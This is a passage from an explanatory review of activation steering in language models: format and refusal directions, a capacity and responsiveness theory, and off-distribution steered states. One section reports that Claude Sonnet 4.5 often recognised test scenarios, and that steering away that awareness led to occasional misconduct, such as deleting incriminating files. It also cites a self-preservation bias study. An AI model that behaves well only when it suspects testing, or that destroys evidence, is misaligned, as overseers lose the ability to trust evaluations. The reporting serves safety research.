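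The directions followed the answer letters rather than the meaning under all five reassignments that Gao and colleagues tried. On a different dataset of moral judgements, the directions mostly followed the meaning. Changing the answer format is an easy test, and without it a gain on a multiple-choice benchmark is weak evidence of what a direction controls.

### Format and invented countries in Gemma

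*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. If it did, a good probe would also be a good steering vector.

The model does use what the pattern shows about output format. When asked for JSON, it always wraps the JSON in a code fence, a marker that displays text as code. The researchers took the unembedding vector for an opening brace and subtracted the one for the fence. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction separates runs that will produce a fence from runs that won't. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the fence every time on a set of 32 simple sums, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect, nor did any of 10 directions made from unrelated pairs of tokens. Transplanting activations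 from a clean run in the same layers also removed the fence in all 10 cases.

This was a favourable case because the direction comes from the model's own output step, so adding it near the end of the model almost directly raises the brace's score relative to the fence's. The difference of means between fenced and clean runs gave a direction nearly perpendicular to this one.

The second behaviour was answering questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe could distinguish 50 such questions from 50 about real things, with a held-out AUROC of 1.000. Part of this distinction is easy to make, since the length of the name's vector in the embedding table alone gave 83% accuracy, before the model had processed anything.

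Galeone and colleagues compared three directions. One was the difference of means between invented and real names. The "caution" direction was the average unembedding vector of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "Paris". They built the refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The first two both detect invented names almost perfectly, but none of the three is close to another:

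| Directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and caution | 0.11 |
| Caution and refusal | 0.12 |
| Difference of means and refusal | −0.06 |

A cosine of 0.12 is an angle of about 83 degrees. Adding the difference of means made the model invent more answers, but adding the caution direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Removing the detection signal left the model's prediction for Norlandia essentially unchanged.

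Across four models, the cosine between caution and refusal was always between 0.12 and 0.20, which Galeone and colleagues treat as a stable signature of the gap between detecting and acting. The word lists offer a duller explanation. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the words had perpendicular vectors of equal length, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

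(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

The same lists would give about the same number in any model. This suggests that the true alignment is even closer to zero, so it doesn't support the idea that detection is control.

### The 15-degree rotation

The researchers then tried a mixture of the two directions, rotating the caution direction 15 degrees towards refusal. The result is 0.97 times the caution direction plus 0.26 times the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to it. They tested it on 115 new questions:

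| Questions | No steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions, such as a treaty (30) | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Easy real facts (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Only one of the 55 real questions led to a false alarm, so the steering clearly worked. It is much less clear whether the rotation helped, because the table omits the unrotated direction. In a smaller trial with 20 invented names, which the paper calls underpowered, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

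Galeone and colleagues concluded that the angle between a detector and a steering direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was near chance for format as well as for questions about invented things, although format is easy to steer. Llama 3.2 1B has a cosine of 0.20 and refuses every question about an invented thing without any steering, while Gemma usually makes something up. The two behaviours differed in how well the steering direction worked as a detector, which the angle doesn't show. The steering direction's AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented things.

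*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested another simple predictor, the distance between positive and negative activations, on 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship with how well steering worked.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Whether a direction works may depend on the text as much as on the direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, made this precise in October 2026. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small step along a direction,

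change in P ≈ step length × capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

- Capacity is how unevenly the step changes the tokens' logits, with likely tokens counting for more. Raising every logit equally would leave the probabilities as they were.
- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 50%, but only 0.1 when P is 1%, because there is little probability to build on.
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the logits and membership of the concept's set of tokens. It runs from −1 to 1.

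If P is 20%, responsiveness is 0.4. With a capacity of 2 and an alignment of 0.5, a step of length 0.1 raises P by 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, to 24%. With an alignment of −0.5, the same step lowers P from 20% to 16%.

Shafran and Geva tested each quantity in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity predicted how much random pushes of many strengths would change the output. The directions that mattered amounted to about 23 to 47 dimensions, or around 1% of the residual stream. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. Random directions had the same limit, so it seems to come from the text. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied between texts, and in most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

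They then added difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text, and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each quantity. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make the model less likely to express that concept.

Some of this follows by definition, because the first-order effect is the product of the three quantities. The experiment also showed that the approximation holds for steps of practical size, and that all three quantities vary enough in ordinary text to matter. A failed steering test in one context is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses a direction.

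One example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Adding the direction for "green" at the final token had a smaller effect on the answer than adding it seven tokens earlier, at the word "green". The final position had the highest capacity, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

Responsiveness may also help explain the trouble with Norlandia. Near the end of the model, the logit lens gave about 99% of the probability to the start of the country's name. That left at most about 1% for all refusal words combined, which caps their responsiveness at about 0.1. Such a low cap would make refusal hard to promote along any direction, though neither group tested this explanation.

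The results also matter for the choice of controls, because difference-of-means directions had about 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length. They therefore disturb the output more, regardless of what they mean. Raj's control for disturbance removes this difference, which remains when directions are matched only on length.

Linear probes had less capacity than differences of means, which fits the earlier distinction between a filter and a pattern. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often did about as well as the simpler difference of means.

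### Steering against evaluation awareness

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to test this by steering the model. The researchers wrote pairs of short prompts, such as one that described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and another that described it as simply having a conversation. They subtracted one prompt's last-token vector from the other's and used the difference to steer the model away from "testing" at every token. They steered with four such pairs and with ten entries from sparse autoencoders, for ideas such as fake or suspicious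 content.

Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misconduct. The rate was 0–5% of scenarios for most vectors and 8–9% at most. Steering along ten random dictionary entries led to no misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as a success for simple methods, because a vector from a single pair of prompts did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of work. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, makes the same point more bluntly. It was a success for an audit because it made an uninformative test informative again without requiring a full account of the mechanism.

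The meaning of the 8% is less certain. Google DeepMind says the model deliberately chose ethical actions in order to pass. Anthropic is more careful, noting that noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. The vectors might also mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would cause misconduct directly. Both companies consider this unlikely but don't rule it out. The prompts never mentioned good or bad conduct, which is some evidence against it.

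The steering may also have made the model less thoughtful. In one transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such actions. The random controls are evidence against simple damage to the model, but the researchers matched the random vectors' lengths to those of the dictionary entries, not the contrast vectors, whose lengths varied. The control is therefore weaker for the best-known result, which used contrast vectors.

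Anthropic also looked for evidence without steering the model. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version, the dictionary entries for fakery and fiction predicted misalignment weakly but better than chance, even among responses that never mentioned a test. This result concerns the model's ordinary behaviour, and it suggests that awareness of tests explains only a small part of that behaviour.

The effect also varied between tests. Misconduct rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The effect may be absent in other models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to suppress awareness of evaluation in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and the model's self-preservation score fell from 33.2% to 22.4%. Steering in the opposite direction also lowered the score, to 27.0%, so general disturbance from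 steering is a likely cause of both drops.

Simpler or less visible methods may sometimes be better. In the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark its suspicions with a section sign, a line in the prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation worked better than any steering vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts they hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms. Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it, but an auditor can't assume that the intervention will always go undetected.

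### States the model never reaches by itself

Successful steering shows that the model can respond to a direction. It doesn't follow that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering, because the added vector may create a state that no text would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example small enough to work through. A layer with four coordinates feeds three units:

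- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers "A" if the three add up to more than zero. There are two natural inputs of each kind, and the mean for A minus the mean for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
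| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the network's answer from B to A on both B inputs, but the first answer changes only because steering activates unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that steering changed both through mechanisms the network normally uses.

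Transplants can cause the same problem if they copy only part of a vector. Suppose the natural vectors all lie within distance 1 of the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including adding a mean difference, moved the activations of real models away from their natural distribution. They stress that this is often harmless, for instance when the changed part doesn't affect later layers.

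Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, a steered vector almost surely matches no vector that any prompt could produce. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they reach only separate points in the space, just as whole numbers are separate points on a line. Adding 0.3 to a whole number never gives another whole number, and neither does adding 0.0000001. The theorem alone proves little about whether steering is misleading, because it applies even to tiny changes.

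In three small models, Mishra and colleagues measured the distance from each steered vector to the vectors that every token in the vocabulary would have produced at that position. None was close, and the nearest was usually the one for the original token. They leave open whether a longer prompt would produce a vector close to the steered one.

Researchers can at least report how large the added vector is relative to the activations it changes. Raj divides its length by the typical length of the activation vectors at that layer. In Galeone and colleagues' Gemma experiments on invented names, the added vector had a length of 15 and the late activation vectors had a length of about 70, which gives a ratio of 0.21. But they added the vector at six layers in a row. If no later block cancelled any of it, the additions came to a total length of 90, which is more than the length of the activation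 vectors.

Steering can also work better when it follows the natural shape of the activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering in a straight line tended to push a model's predictions far from the intended ones, while steering along the curve where the natural activations lie kept them much closer. In the four-coordinate example, moving the first steered vector to the nearest point between the two A vectors gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then inactive, and the network outputs "B" again.
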